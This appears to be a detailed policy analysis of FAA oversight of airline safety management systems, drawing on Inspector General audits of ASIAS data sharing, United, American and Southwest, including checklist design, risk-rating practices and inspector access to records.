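DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) describes how the system handles these data. Airlines remove information that would identify the crew or the company before they submit data. The MITRE Corporation, which runs a research centre for the FAA, stores the data and combines them with the public sources. An executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions decides what MITRE may study. The board sends the results to joint teams of government and industry, which decide whether action is needed. In one early study, analysts examined reports that ground-proximity warnings in Northern California were often false or overcautious, and the FAA later used the findings to locate other places in the country with many such warnings.

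By January 2013, the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system had access to more than 136,000 Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports and to recorder data from over 9 million flights. The number of participating airlines had grown from 11 to 44, and those 44 accounted for 95 percent of Part 121 operations.

That last figure overstates the coverage, since an airline counts as a participant even if it contributes only some kinds of data. ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41 percent of Part 121 operations. One airline told auditors it captured 60 to 75 percent of its recorder data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download it all. Some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year were missing altogether. ASIAS also had far fewer reports from mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew than from pilots, so it was probably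 less useful for finding risks in maintenance, the subject of most of the airline audits, than in flying.

### Why inspectors could not see the confidential data

The FAA did not let its inspectors use the confidential part of ASIAS to oversee airlines. Only about 70 FAA accounts had access, mostly for people who ran the programme or sat on its board and joint teams. The DOT Office of Inspector General attributed the restriction to "complex data protection agreements" with the contributors. FAA officials said nobody had intended the data for surveillance.

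There is a good argument for the restriction. Airlines join these programmes voluntarily, and the FAA cannot require them to share what they collect. A pilot who reports descending too low expects that the report will not lead to punishment. If an inspector arrived the next month with questions about low approaches, pilots would have reason to stop reporting, and the airline would have reason to stop contributing. If they did, the FAA would lose data it cannot get any other way. Participation quadrupled under these rules, which is some evidence that airlines trusted them, although the FAA was also urging airlines to join after a Colgan Air crash in 2009.

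The argument for confidentiality is much stronger for individual reports than for national trends. The auditors recommended giving inspectors aggregated trends without identifying details, through a protected channel and on a fixed schedule. If the data showed a recurring problem with an aircraft type, inspectors at every airline with that type could check for it without anyone learning which airlines had reported it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had reached a similar view after the Colgan crash, in which the aircraft stalled on approach. Colgan had no working recorder-data programme, and the board thought the airline might have benefited from other operators' information about that aircraft type, including data on stall warnings.

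Aggregation does not completely remove the difficulty. If only two or three airlines fly an aircraft type, an inspector could probably guess which one produced the trend. The FAA could make this harder by withholding trends based on very few airlines. An inspector who uses a trend to plan inspections is also indirectly using voluntary data for surveillance. The FAA would have to persuade airlines and pilots' unions to accept this, because they sit on the board that controls the data.

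### What inspectors said, and what they used

For the 2013 audit, the OIG surveyed all 893 inspectors and analysts responsible for Part 121 airlines at 26 randomly selected FAA offices. Of the 475 who replied, 292 knew something about ASIAS, and 216 of those (74 percent) said that access to national trends from the confidential programmes would improve oversight.

The 216 were about 45 percent of respondents, and about 37 percent of respondents had never heard of ASIAS or did not know what it could do. Inspectors interested in data may also have been more likely to answer. Almost none of the inspectors had worked with the trends, so the survey measured their expectations. Still, they described a specific use, which was to feed the trends into the tool that calculated ATOS's risk scores, so that a problem at similar airlines would raise the score for the same area at their own airline.

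It is uncertain how much this would have helped. Only five of the 76 safety measures that the main joint team for commercial aviation identified between 2007 and the audit came from confidential ASIAS data. The data may have contained less than inspectors hoped, but analysts had hardly begun to use it, since the FAA had completed only seven studies of the kind the board commissions by January 2013.

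Inspectors could already use the public part of ASIAS, and 515 staff in the FAA's Flight Standards Service, which employs the inspectors, had accounts for it. Yet 78 percent of the respondents who were familiar with ASIAS did not use it for overseeing airlines. Inspectors said they could get the same data from other FAA databases, including SPAS, which FAA guidance recommended and some found easier to use. Their reason seems sensible, though the confidential trends would have been new to them.

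The OIG had already reported in 2009 that the FAA had no process for analysing ASAP reports nationally, and the FAA promised to send trends to its inspectors by December 2010. It later moved the date to December 2015 so that it could connect ASIAS with SAS, which was two years late. By 2013 it had not worked out how the two systems would exchange data. The headquarters office that was supposed to turn national trends into inspection instructions told the auditors it needed the confidential data to do this, but ASIAS officials said they could not give that office direct access. The FAA agreed to all four of the OIG's recommendations.

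Congress asked for a follow-up in 2018, and DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found much the same situation. ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which by the FAA's estimate represented 99 percent of airline operations. Inspectors received some information from it but still had no access to national trends, twelve years after the OIG first raised the issue. The FAA had also postponed its goal of using ASIAS to predict risks before an accident. Its 2013 plan scheduled the last improvements toward that goal for 2018, but the agency now expected to finish in 2025.

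Inspectors still rarely used the public part. The auditors gave two reasons: a lack of guidance and the availability of similar data elsewhere. Guidance would help inspectors who did not know what the system was for, but not those who already had similar data in SPAS. The DOT Office of Inspector General allowed for this by recommending that the FAA determine whether the public part benefits inspectors and issue guidance only if it does. The FAA accepted all three recommendations in the follow-up and planned to complete them by 30 June 2022, according to HSToday.

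### Access to United's own safety records

The FAA agreed not to give its inspectors access to ASIAS data. At United, the OIG found that inspectors had trouble getting access to the airline's records, although FAA policy lets them request and review SMS records under certain conditions. Some inspectors did not know about this policy, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*. The auditors blamed the FAA for not training its staff to obtain and handle such data.

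Inspectors who did ask for records could view them only under the airline's restrictions. AirlineGeeks quotes inspectors who told the auditors that United did not allow remote access to its SMS records. Instead, the airline would show parts of them on screen in a virtual meeting, where inspectors could take notes but not photographs or screenshots. Inspectors could also read the records under supervision at a United facility, but they could not take any away.

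These conditions might be adequate for checking a single fact, such as whether United had assessed the risk of a certain fault, but they are much less suited to finding a trend. An inspector who suspects that the airline keeps rating similar faults as low risk would need to compare a year's risk assessments with each other, with service difficulty reports and with the FAA's own findings. Someone working from notes on selected extracts can't do that, and can't easily show a colleague what the records contained. The audit concluded that the gap in access kept inspectors from fully evaluating maintenance problems and risk trends, according to The Independent's *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance*.

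United also has a reason for its caution. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal agencies' records, and the auditors acknowledged that the Act does not categorically exempt SMS data. The public cannot use the Act to obtain a risk assessment that stays on United's computers, but may be able to obtain a copy held by the FAA. A frank assessment might say that a certain failure is likely and could kill people, and an airline that expected this to appear in a newspaper or in court would be tempted to write something blander. The SMS would then become less useful to both the airline and the FAA.

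FAA rules partly address the access problem by letting airlines mark SMS data as confidential, to indicate that the agency should withhold them from the public. The OIG recommended that the FAA teach its whole inspector workforce about these protections. It also recommended that the agency's analysts help its airline offices study the questions that inspectors had answered "not observable", which leave a gap in the FAA's own data. The FAA agreed wholly or partly with every recommendation and said it would finish by the end of 2026. In its statement on the audit, United said that it works closely with the FAA every day but did not address the access problem.

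Better training should help inspectors who did not know what they could ask for, but it will do less for those who ask and get only extracts, because marking a record confidential does not guarantee that it stays private, and United's lawyers presumably know this. In 2025, DOT OIG found that delays in getting SkyWest's data had slowed the correction of the airline's violations, and it recommended a procedure for CMOs to escalate such delays. The two audits cover only two airlines, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to United. An escalation procedure would at least give inspectors a recourse when an airline is slow to produce its records or shows only part of them.

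## Inspection checklists for safety management systems

The FAA gives inspectors a checklist, called a Data Collection Tool, to guide their review of an airline's safety management system (SMS) records. The version used at American Airlines had 21 questions. Inspectors in the FAA's certificate management office for the airline evaluate its SMS every year. In the 2021 audit of American's oversight, inspectors told the Inspector General's auditors that the way the FAA had written the checklist kept them from examining the SMS in enough detail. The FAA saw no need to rewrite it, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

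### Truthful answers about a failing system

According to DOT OIG, inspectors use the questions in a typical inspection to determine whether the airline's managers have enough authority and effective processes to operate an SMS. FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, the 2015 rule that made these systems compulsory, describes an SMS as a "process-oriented approach to managing safety", so an inspector checking compliance naturally begins with whether the airline has set up the required processes and put someone in charge of them.

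The auditors reproduced one of the 21 questions, which concerns the accountable executive, the person with final authority over the airline's operations and ultimate responsibility for their safety. The inspector must say whether the airline's process measurements were "used to evaluate the performance of the Accountable Executive process" and, if necessary, to implement corrective action. The wording seems to combine process measures, one of the FAA's six safety attributes, with the SMS rule's requirement for an accountable executive. The FAA can use a question like that for any airline, but inspectors may struggle to tell what evidence they need to answer it.

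Suppose an inspector puts the question to the invented airline whose engines kept shutting down in flight. The chief executive, who is also the accountable executive, must chair a safety review every quarter, and the safety department records whether he does. The department finds that he missed the spring review, and the airline holds a replacement two weeks later. The inspector can truthfully answer "yes" because the airline measured the process and corrected a lapse. But if nobody entered the engine shutdowns in the SMS as a hazard, the chief executive has chaired four meetings at which the airline's most serious problem did not come up. The inspector might also ask whether the airline has specified who may accept a risk, or whether staff have a procedure for reporting hazards, and get a truthful "yes" each time.

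To find the failure, the inspector would instead have to start with an engine shutdown that the FAA already knew about and look for records of it in the SMS. The inspector would check whether the airline recorded a hazard, rated it, chose a control, and followed up to see whether the control worked.

The FAA has been moving towards checks of this kind. Bell's interim technical report for the agency describes performance-based oversight, in which regulators assess how effectively an organisation's management system achieves defined safety objectives. The design and performance assessments in SAS already reflect this distinction. An SMS is difficult to assess because it is a process for managing other processes, so an inspector can collect evidence that it runs as designed without examining an engine.

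One question out of 21 is weak evidence of a checklist's quality. The results inspectors got with the checklist at American are better evidence.

### Three inspections of American

In January 2020 a single inspector carried out the routine inspection of American's SMS and reported a problem on one of the 21 questions.

That autumn, FAA headquarters told the offices overseeing all major airlines to report on the overall effectiveness of their airlines' SMS. It drew up a special checklist of six high-level questions to establish whether the airlines had made progress since adopting the systems. Inspectors did not have to collect any new data. The principal inspector for American reported no findings.

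Meanwhile, the American office was doing another routine inspection with the same checklist as in January. For the first time, it used a team to inspect the SMS, with six inspectors each taking specific parts of the system. Between October 2020 and March 2021, they reported 27 findings on 19 of the checklist's 21 questions.

| Inspection | Dates | Who did it | Checklist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
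| Routine | January 2020 | One inspector | 21 questions | A finding on 1 question |
| National review | October to December 2020 | One inspector | 6 high-level questions, no new data | No findings |
| Routine, as a team | October 2020 to March 2021 | Six inspectors | The same 21 questions, with a workaround | 27 findings, on 19 questions |

The headquarters review is the least informative of the three. A principal inspector with no new data can only report what the office already believes, and the latest completed inspection had found almost nothing. The reply may have been correct, because an airline can have made progress since 2018 and still have a weak SMS. The team was still working in December, and the auditors did not establish how much the principal inspector knew by then about its results. Headquarters had asked every major airline's office for the same report, but the auditors give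 only the reply for American. If other offices answered the same way, the agency's managers received reassuring replies based on no new evidence.

### How the team got round the checklist

The team's answer to the question about the accountable executive is an example of what the auditors called a workaround. The inspectors recorded two examples of aircraft that American had flown in an unairworthy condition. These details had no bearing on whether the airline measured or corrected the executive's performance. The inspectors had apparently used the question to record what they learned when they examined the SMS more closely. FAA guidance did not provide for this, but DOT OIG said the workaround allowed a more comprehensive review.

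The team also sampled American's compliance actions and voluntary disclosures, all of which the local office had already reviewed and approved. This let the team check what the airline had done under its SMS about each known violation. One aircraft had flown 1,002 cycles (a cycle is one take-off and one landing) with missing engine bushings and an improperly installed engine mount strut, and the team found no risk assessment for these problems. Another aircraft had made two commercial flights with unresolved mechanical discrepancies, and American had no documents showing that anyone had identified the risk.

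The team also found that American couldn't provide data showing that it had validated its corrective actions for events it had reported voluntarily, or that those actions had reduced the risk. A discrepancy from early 2020 was still unresolved. In one case, the "primary cause" American listed did not match the root cause in its disclosure to the FAA. Other findings included problems with maintenance manuals and training, and a pattern of hazards placed in the wrong risk category, which can distort how airlines rate them.

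An inspector who checked only whether American had a procedure for identifying hazards could have missed nearly all of this. The procedure existed, but staff had not applied it to aircraft that the airline had reported to the FAA.

The audit team judged that American's responses in the sampled cases lacked enough detail to justify the root causes, corrections and controls that the local FAA office had accepted. American's public reply gave no specifics. A spokeswoman said the airline planned to work with the FAA to "continuously refine and improve our safety controls", according to IMPO's *Watchdog Finds Flaws in FAA's American Airlines Oversight*.

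In its action plan responding to the OIG's list of its main management challenges, the FAA later stated that internal reviews had already produced findings similar to those in the American audit (FAA, 2022). This is a fair claim about the SMS, since the auditors' best evidence came from a team of FAA inspectors. The quality of that evidence is also a good argument for sending such teams more often.

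### What the comparison can show

The OIG based two of its seven recommendations largely on the contrast between one finding and 27. It asked the FAA to develop a team approach for periodically assessing an airline's SMS (Recommendation 5) and to revise the checklist so that inspectors could do more detailed reviews and document the results accurately (Recommendation 7).

The January inspection almost certainly missed problems, because weaknesses in manuals, training, hazard records and corrective actions are unlikely to have all developed in the nine months before the team started. But some of the team's findings may not have been visible in January. American disclosed at least two of the cases during 2020, and the unresolved discrepancy dated from early that year. The auditors do not date most of the others.

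A great deal else had changed between the two inspections:

- six inspectors did the work instead of one
- they used the workaround instead of answering the questions as written
- they reopened cases that the office had closed
- they worked over a period of up to six months, against a single month for the January inspection
- the pandemic had intervened, and American had decommissioned more than 150 aircraft and retired five aircraft types

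The OIG's audit ran from November 2019 to August 2021, so the office was also being audited while it inspected American's SMS. This might well have made the inspectors more thorough than usual, and if so, another team at another airline would find less. Neither the FAA nor the OIG discusses this difference.

The two scores also do not measure quite the same thing. In January, a finding on a question presumably meant a problem with the subject of that question. The team recorded at least some of its findings under questions that those findings did not answer, so the figure of 19 out of 21 depends partly on where the inspectors chose to record them. It does not prove that 19 separate parts of American's SMS were failing. The individual findings are more reliable than the count, because an aircraft that flew 1,002 cycles without a risk assessment is a problem wherever the inspector records it.

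FAA officials attributed the high number to both the division of the SMS among six inspectors and the workaround, but nobody tried to separate the two effects. In defending recommendation 5, DOT OIG wrote that the team had made a more comprehensive assessment than a single inspector could accomplish, which goes further than the evidence. One inspector who started from American's disclosures and ignored the checklist's wording might, with enough time, have found a good part of what the team found, while six inspectors who answered the 21 questions as written might have found little more than the single inspector did in January.

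In 2005, GAO repeated an earlier conclusion that teams of inspectors are generally more effective than individuals at identifying inspection activities. That conclusion was about choosing what to inspect under the FAA's old Surveillance and Evaluation Program, so it doesn't settle whether teams are better at carrying out inspections.

The FAA could have tested this with fairly little effort by asking single inspectors at a few airlines to use the workaround and teams at a few others to answer the questions as written. The result would matter because the two remedies require such different amounts of staff time. New questions or guidance would take a few people at headquarters some months. A team of six inspectors is about a tenth of American's office, and a small airline's office could not form one without stopping most of its other work.

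### Whether the FAA already had teams

The FAA formally agreed with recommendation 5 but proposed to meet it with an existing program, the National Certificate Holder Evaluation Program (CHEP). In its reply of 22 September 2021, the agency objected to the suggestion that no team existed to assess an airline's SMS. CHEP's independent national teams, whose scores the FAA reported to Congress, had done in-depth evaluations of Part 121 airlines since 2005.

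The FAA also said in the programme's defence that CHEP teams check how an airline applies the safety attributes within its technical processes, and that those attributes correspond directly to the SMS requirements in Part 5. It added that a team must evaluate any airline whose risk factors increase, regardless of the schedule. The FAA promised to add custom DCTs on the SMS to the programme by 31 March 2022.

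DOT OIG replied that this did not meet the intent of the recommendation. Outside inspectors carry out a CHEP evaluation every five years to judge whether the airline can comply with federal regulations, whereas the local office evaluates the SMS every year. The auditors wanted teams to do the local evaluations and asked the FAA to reconsider.

The OIG's five-year figure leaves out extra visits. United had one after its incidents in 2024, and the FAA said it found no significant safety issues, according to an Aviation Week article reproduced in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*. But such visits come after the incidents that a working SMS is supposed to prevent. Five years may also be optimistic for ordinary visits. At the 2019 rate of 11 evaluations a year, the FAA would need more than eight years to evaluate the 94 Part 121 airlines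 it oversaw in 2010. This is only a rough estimate, because the number of airlines has changed since then and 2019 may have been a slow year.

The FAA's point about safety attributes seems weak. Inspectors can learn a lot about how carefully an airline designs its work by checking, across the whole airline, that processes such as engine monitoring have an owner, a written procedure and some controls. But these checks are largely the kind that inspectors at American found too shallow. They don't show whether anyone noticed that engines were failing more often.

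Independence is a better argument for CHEP, though the agency mentions it only in passing. Much of what the American team found concerned cases its own office had approved, and inspectors from elsewhere have no earlier decisions to defend. To its credit, the American team did criticise its own office, but auditors were watching. An annual local team would visit more often and know the airline better, while a national team would be freer to criticise the local office. The FAA would probably benefit from both if it had the staff.

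### Whether the checklist needed revising

The FAA agreed only in part with recommendation 7. It said that it regularly updates its DCTs in response to user feedback and did not believe the SMS checklist needed a specific revision. Instead, it offered to issue new guidance by 30 September 2022 clarifying that inspectors should not view the checklists as limiting and explaining how to use the existing ones for a thorough assessment.

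The American team's work is the FAA's best evidence that the checklist needs no revision. The team made 27 findings with the existing checklist, so determined inspectors could look further while using it. On this view, the problem was that inspectors believed they had to keep to the questions, and guidance is the right way to correct that belief. The OIG was willing to accept guidance instead of a revision if the guidance showed inspectors how to conduct and document a thorough review with the current checklist. The OIG also wanted to know how the FAA had determined that no revision was necessary, given what inspectors had told the auditors.

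The FAA's position is weakest on documentation, which was half of what the OIG had asked for. If inspectors record an unairworthy aircraft under a question about the accountable executive, a colleague who later checks whether American assesses its risks properly has no reason to look there. The averages that FAA analysts calculate across similar airlines also depend on consistent scoring, and the FAA lists standardised protocols among the main purposes of SAS. If each office adapts the questions in its own way, scores on the same question are no longer comparable between airlines. Guidance that only encouraged inspectors to go beyond the questions would produce more records that are hard to find or compare.

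A longer, more detailed checklist also has drawbacks. Airlines can see their own DCTs, and if they know exactly which records an inspector will request, they can put those records in order. A more modest revision would be to add a question for which inspectors would pick several recent violations, trace each one through the airline's SMS and record the step, if any, at which the system failed. Airlines could not easily prepare for that without running the system well, and the findings would all be in one place.

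The FAA's two replies are also somewhat inconsistent. The agency proposed custom SMS checklists for its national teams but maintained that the checklist used by local inspectors needed no specific change. If the new questions were better, local inspectors could presumably have used them too.

### What became of the two recommendations

When the OIG published the report in October 2021, it classed both recommendations as open and unresolved and asked the FAA for more information within 30 days. As far as public records show, the OIG has closed neither. The FAA may well have issued guidance or changed the national programme since then without giving the OIG enough evidence to close them. In its 2022 action plan, the FAA said it agreed with most of the findings on American Airlines and was using safety risk management practices to address them, but it did not mention the checklist or local teams.

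Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that, by the time of the United audit in February 2026, the FAA had not carried out all of the recommendations made since 2019 to improve its reviews of airlines' SMS and data. AVweb reported the same criticism, but neither article identifies the outstanding recommendations. An Aviation Week article reproduced by JDA Aviation Technology Solutions reports that the FAA had dealt with most of the issues from earlier audits, but that inspectors still struggled to use SMS data.

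The OIG seems to have shifted its attention from the checklist to the inspectors who fill it in. None of its six recommendations in the United audit concerned the SMS checklist or team inspections. In one, it asked the FAA to teach inspectors how to use airlines' SMS data in their own risk assessments. At SkyWest, FAA guidance did not match the documentation options in SAS, and the OIG recommended updated guidance and training for principal inspectors. This is close to the remedy the FAA had offered for the SMS checklist in 2021.

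## Checking an airline's own risk ratings

A team of FAA inspectors examining American's safety management system (SMS) found hazards that the airline had put in the wrong risk category, including some in cases the inspectors' own office had already closed. The category affects the risk rating, which determines how the airline responds, so an inspector who accepts a rating without checking it also accepts most of that response. At Southwest, the FAA used a low rating to justify letting a violation continue.

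### How a risk matrix works

FAA's *Safety Management System* (2026), part of the agency's guidance for inspectors, defines risk as the combination of the predicted severity and likelihood of a hazard's potential effect. An airline has to assess risk when it introduces or revises a system, develops a procedure, or finds a new hazard or an ineffective control.

American Airlines rates risks with a matrix, a grid that combines severity and likelihood. The matrix below is a made-up example for the fictional airline whose engines kept shutting down in flight.

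| Severity of the outcome | Unlikely | Occasional | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a late arrival | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| Major, such as injuries | Low | Moderate | Serious |
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of an aircraft | Moderate | Serious | Unacceptable |

Suppose a safety analyst assumes that an engine shutdown leads to a diversion and a late arrival. The outcome is minor and shutdowns have become occasional, so the rating is low. A colleague considers what happens if the second engine fails before the crew can land. That is unlikely but catastrophic, so the rating is moderate. Both analysts have used the matrix correctly, but they rated different outcomes.

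The rating also determines who must approve the airline's response. At American, a director has to approve the plan for a moderate risk, and a vice president or someone more senior has to approve it for a serious one. If the invented airline does the same and lets a shop manager accept low risks, then under the first analyst's rating the decision about the engines stays with a manager who can't change the oil limits. Under the second analyst's rating, it goes to a director, who can probably pay to remove worn engines early.

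FAA guidance makes the managers who run an operation accountable for accepting its risks. They know the work best, but they also bear the cost of repairs or cancelled flights. Requiring someone more senior to sign off on larger risks offsets that conflict of interest, provided the risks are rated correctly.

The FAA doesn't prescribe a risk matrix, because the SMS rule sets out what an airline must achieve and leaves the method to the airline. If an airline submits a revision to its SMS, the FAA doesn't have to evaluate the new design and instead monitors how the system performs (FAA, 2025). An airline could presumably change its matrix without anyone at the FAA reviewing the change until an inspector looked at the resulting ratings.

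### The evacuation slide at American

American flew an aircraft with an inoperative emergency evacuation slide for 877 days before reporting the violation to the FAA. The airline classified the case under "accident or incident" and rated it moderate, so a director had to approve the response plan. In its 2021 audit, DOT OIG noted that the rating could have risen to "serious" under the "airworthiness" category. American would then have needed different corrective actions, and a vice president or more senior executive would have had to accept the plan.

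The auditors did not publish the matrix, so it is unclear exactly how the category changes the rating. Each category probably has its own severity scale. In the accident category, staff would ask how likely passengers were to need that slide, and on almost every flight nobody needs it. In the airworthiness category, they would ask whether the aircraft was fit to fly, and for more than two years it was not.

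The OIG objected that American had used "accident or incident" although neither had occurred. This objection is weak because a risk rating concerns what could happen, and evacuation slides are there for accidents. The FAA's team of inspectors made a better criticism, that American's hazard record did not mention that the airline had flown an unairworthy aircraft for 877 days. A maintenance system that let an aircraft fly that long with a broken slide was a separate hazard that could have affected others in a fleet of nearly 900, and a vice president would have been the right person to look into it.

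American's guidance listed 14 severity categories, but its matrix used only five:

- accident or incident
- employee or customer injury
- operational event
- security
- systems or processes

An airline official said that only these five categories could lead to an accident, an incident, or an injury or threat of injury to employees. That criterion is close to the FAA's definition of a hazard, but it doesn't explain why American rarely used "airworthiness", since an unairworthy aircraft can cause an accident. American also rarely used "regulatory". The FAA told the auditors that either category could result in higher ratings. Employees needed management approval to use "regulatory", but apparently not to use the five ordinary categories.

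### Low ratings at American

The auditors sampled 60 closed compliance actions at American, which contained 193 findings. American had rated 141 of them (73 percent) as low or very low risk. The table shows three that the auditors picked out, all of which American put in the "operational event" category. The last column, which is not from the audit, gives a worse outcome that an inspector might have asked about.

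| What the mechanic did | Outcome given if the violation had continued | Rating | A worse outcome to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not inspect for bird-strike damage | The aircraft departed without the inspection | Low | Damage to an engine or the airframe goes unnoticed |
| Did not check an engine for leaks | The task card would still lack a signature stamp | Very low | The engine leaks in flight |
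| Recorded tyre pressure checks without using a gauge | The airline would not have tracked its gauges as its manual requires | Very low | A tyre fails during take-off or landing |

The hazard in skipping a leak check is an undetected leak, and the stamp only records that someone did the check. If a missing stamp is treated as the worst result, "very low" is the correct rating, but choosing that outcome settled the severity before anyone consulted the matrix.

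The 73 percent does not by itself show that American underrated its risks. Many maintenance violations are minor, and a missing signature for properly done work may well deserve the lowest rating. The auditors did not re-rate the 141 findings, and they presumably chose the three examples because they looked bad. They concluded that the FAA could not verify whether these findings were low risk, because its inspectors had not evaluated the ratings.

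Inspectors are required to evaluate an airline's risk ratings, but they told the auditors that their SMS training had been an overview that lacked detail on how to do so. The OIG interviewed 17 inspectors about American's maintenance but doesn't say how many made this complaint. The slide case is consistent with the complaint, because the local office accepted American's account and closed the case. The FAA's own team later judged that the airline had identified the wrong hazard category and the wrong controls.

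According to a notice to inspectors, the FAA planned to add its own risk matrix to the Safety Assurance System (SAS) in January or February 2020, with severity descriptions and likelihood thresholds from its policy on safety risk management. Inspectors use the matrix to reach a conclusion about their own assessments. They could also have used it to rate American's slide and asked the airline to explain any difference, as a quick check on the airline's "moderate" rating. The audit does not mention anyone doing so.

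### Southwest's baggage weights

In January 2018 the FAA learned that Southwest was giving pilots inaccurate weight and balance figures for their aircraft. Pilots had been filing more safety reports, and the agency opened an investigation. The errors arose in both the hand count and the data entry. In February Southwest made a voluntary disclosure about one flight. The airline then agreed to an audit of 25 percent of its daily flights, meant to show how often violations occurred, and to investigate discrepancies above 300 pounds. It would continue to report those above 1,500 pounds as voluntary disclosures.

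FAA regulations require accurate weight and balance data, but the agency has no definition of "accurate". Southwest submitted an analysis concluding that errors below 1,500 pounds did not harm safety. According to DOT OIG's 2020 audit, the FAA did not accept this as a definition of accuracy but still used the figure to decide which errors the airline had to report as violations.

The OIG counted more than 4,000 errors of 300 pounds or more between March 2018 and July 2019, about 240 a month. Between 7 and 24 a month exceeded 1,500 pounds. The largest error in each month ranged from just under 3,000 pounds to nearly 7,000. The trend over the period was downward. Even at 24 a month, errors above 1,500 pounds would have totalled only about 400, so Southwest did not have to disclose roughly nine in ten of the errors the OIG counted.

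The audit gives no error rate per flight, so it is unclear whether 240 errors a month was a large or a tiny share of flights. The OIG also does not state whether all the errors came from the flights that Southwest audited. If they did, and those flights were typical, the true total would have been about four times as high. The agreement's first purpose was to establish how often errors occurred, so someone at Southwest or the FAA presumably had the rate.

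The FAA's inspectors did not make sure that Southwest took the steps it had agreed to. They also did not follow the voluntary disclosure rules, because they accepted reports while the errors continued and let Southwest put repeated events under a single disclosure. The principal inspector considered this acceptable because the airline had justified the errors as low risk, and added that it would reduce the office's administrative work. The FAA repeatedly gave Southwest more time to find the cause and eventually closed its investigation without enforcement action.

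### Why a low rating does not excuse a violation

The OIG held that the FAA had in effect allowed Southwest to use its SMS as a "substitute" for compliance, contrary to 14 CFR 5.3(c). Under the rule in force at the time, an SMS had to "ensure compliance with the relevant regulatory standards" in the FAA's regulations (*Code of Federal Regulations*, 2024).

The OIG bases its argument on the FAA's position that breaking a regulation is itself an unacceptable risk. An airline can use its SMS to accept risks that the regulations leave to its judgment, but it can't accept a violation, whatever rating it gives. It can lawfully keep operating out of compliance only with an exemption from the FAA Administrator, which Southwest didn't have. A principal inspector in effect gave Southwest an exemption, relying on the airline's own analysis while it was under investigation.

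The inspector's approach has some merit. Airlines that count bags by hand will make mistakes, and if "accurate" meant exact, a single miscounted suitcase would be a violation. Some tolerance is sensible, and an estimate of how much error an aircraft can safely absorb is a reasonable basis for it. But the FAA could have set a tolerance itself and applied it to every airline. Instead, it treated Southwest's figure as a standard after declining to adopt it as one.

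An airline can also properly use risk ratings to decide which violations to fix first, starting with the most dangerous. But low risk becomes a weaker reason to delay a fix as time passes, because a violation that always ranks last never gets fixed. The errors at Southwest persisted for nearly two years under a policy the FAA had designed to achieve rapid compliance.

The same reasoning appeared when the FAA agreed to let Southwest keep flying 88 second-hand aircraft before anyone had confirmed that they met US standards. The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation, which investigates whistleblowers' disclosures, later examined the conduct of the FAA office overseeing Southwest. The resulting report, which the Department of Transportation (2022) sent to the federal Office of Special Counsel, quotes an email from a supervisory maintenance inspector who could find no order or regulation that allowed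 a principal inspector to grant such permission alone.

The investigators also described an earlier inquiry, from September 2020, which found that the Southwest office had authorised a violation although the FAA had no approved process for doing so. The local office was only partly at fault, because FAA headquarters had not given inspectors enough guidance on how risk-based decisions relate to exemptions. The FAA completed the inquiry's six recommendations in February 2022.

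The FAA has since made the prohibition more explicit. When it amended the SMS rule in 2024, it turned section 5.3 into a list of definitions and moved the general requirements to section 5.5. Eick (2024) explained in *Part 5 Overview*, an FAA presentation, that an airline cannot use its SMS to avoid complying with any applicable regulation. The FAA's 2026 guidance more specifically bars airlines from substituting their own risk acceptance for compliance, bypassing the exemption process, or using an SMS to delay compliance, which is almost exactly what happened in the Southwest case.

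In its ninth recommendation, the OIG had asked for a management control to keep airlines and inspectors from using an SMS in this way. Clear wording helps because an inspector can cite it when an airline presents a low rating as a reason to wait. But the Southwest inspectors broke existing guidance, so the wording will have limited effect unless managers check how inspectors apply it.

### The FAA's reply and the later error rate

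The FAA agreed with all 11 recommendations in the DOT OIG audit and conceded that the Southwest office had at times departed from FAA guidance on weight and balance. In its defence, it said the office that oversees Alaska Airlines had independently evaluated Southwest's weight-and-balance programme and the Southwest office's work in July 2018. The Alaska office concluded that the approach to safety assurance was appropriate and that Southwest's actions had improved the programme. The FAA added that the problems rarely involved a miscount that significantly affected how an aircraft was loaded.

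The Alaska office's review deserves some weight, since its inspectors had no earlier decisions about Southwest to defend. But they reviewed the plan only about four months into the 17-month period for which the OIG counted errors. The plan may well have looked sound in July 2018, and the OIG's main complaint was that inspectors did not make sure afterward that Southwest carried it out. The FAA's letter gives only the review's conclusions, not what the Alaska inspectors examined. Even if the plan was good, any remaining errors would still have been unlawful.

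The claim that serious miscounts were rare is plausible if "significantly" means more than 1,500 pounds, because errors that large were a small share of the total. But the 1,500-pound threshold is Southwest's, and every month in the period had at least one error of nearly 3,000 pounds or more.

The FAA said it closed its enforcement case because Southwest had reported the violation voluntarily. If, as the OIG found, the disclosures did not meet the conditions for protection, this defence is circular. The FAA later increased its oversight. It appointed new managers to the Southwest office in June 2019, and in September and October inspectors completed 202 custom checklists on weight and balance. The checklists led to a new compliance action on 29 October 2019, five days after the OIG formally briefed the FAA on its concerns.

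The FAA treated a different weight problem at Southwest much more severely. In January 2020 it proposed a $3.92 million civil penalty because the airline had operated 44 aircraft in 2018 with inaccurate weight data. Southwest said the mistake arose when it transferred aircraft weights between computer systems in spring 2018, and that it reported the problem in late July and fixed it in early August, according to Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*. The airline paid $200,000 in 2021, and the FAA deferred the rest because of the corrections Southwest had made.

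A wrong empty weight affects every flight an aircraft makes, while a miscounted load affects only one. Even so, the FAA proposed a large penalty for the empty-weight errors, which Southwest says it corrected within weeks of finding them, and no penalty for the baggage errors, which continued for nearly two years.

Southwest's figures improved. The Department of Transportation reported that the airline's error rate had stayed below 0.5 percent since September 2020. The OIG verified the data independently, found no inconsistencies and closed its recommendation on weight and balance. Between July and December 2021, FAA inspectors recorded two negative findings across nearly 200 inspection questions. The improvement is hard to quantify because the investigators give neither an earlier rate nor the size of error they counted. Part of the period also fell during the pandemic, when airlines carried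 far fewer passengers and bags.

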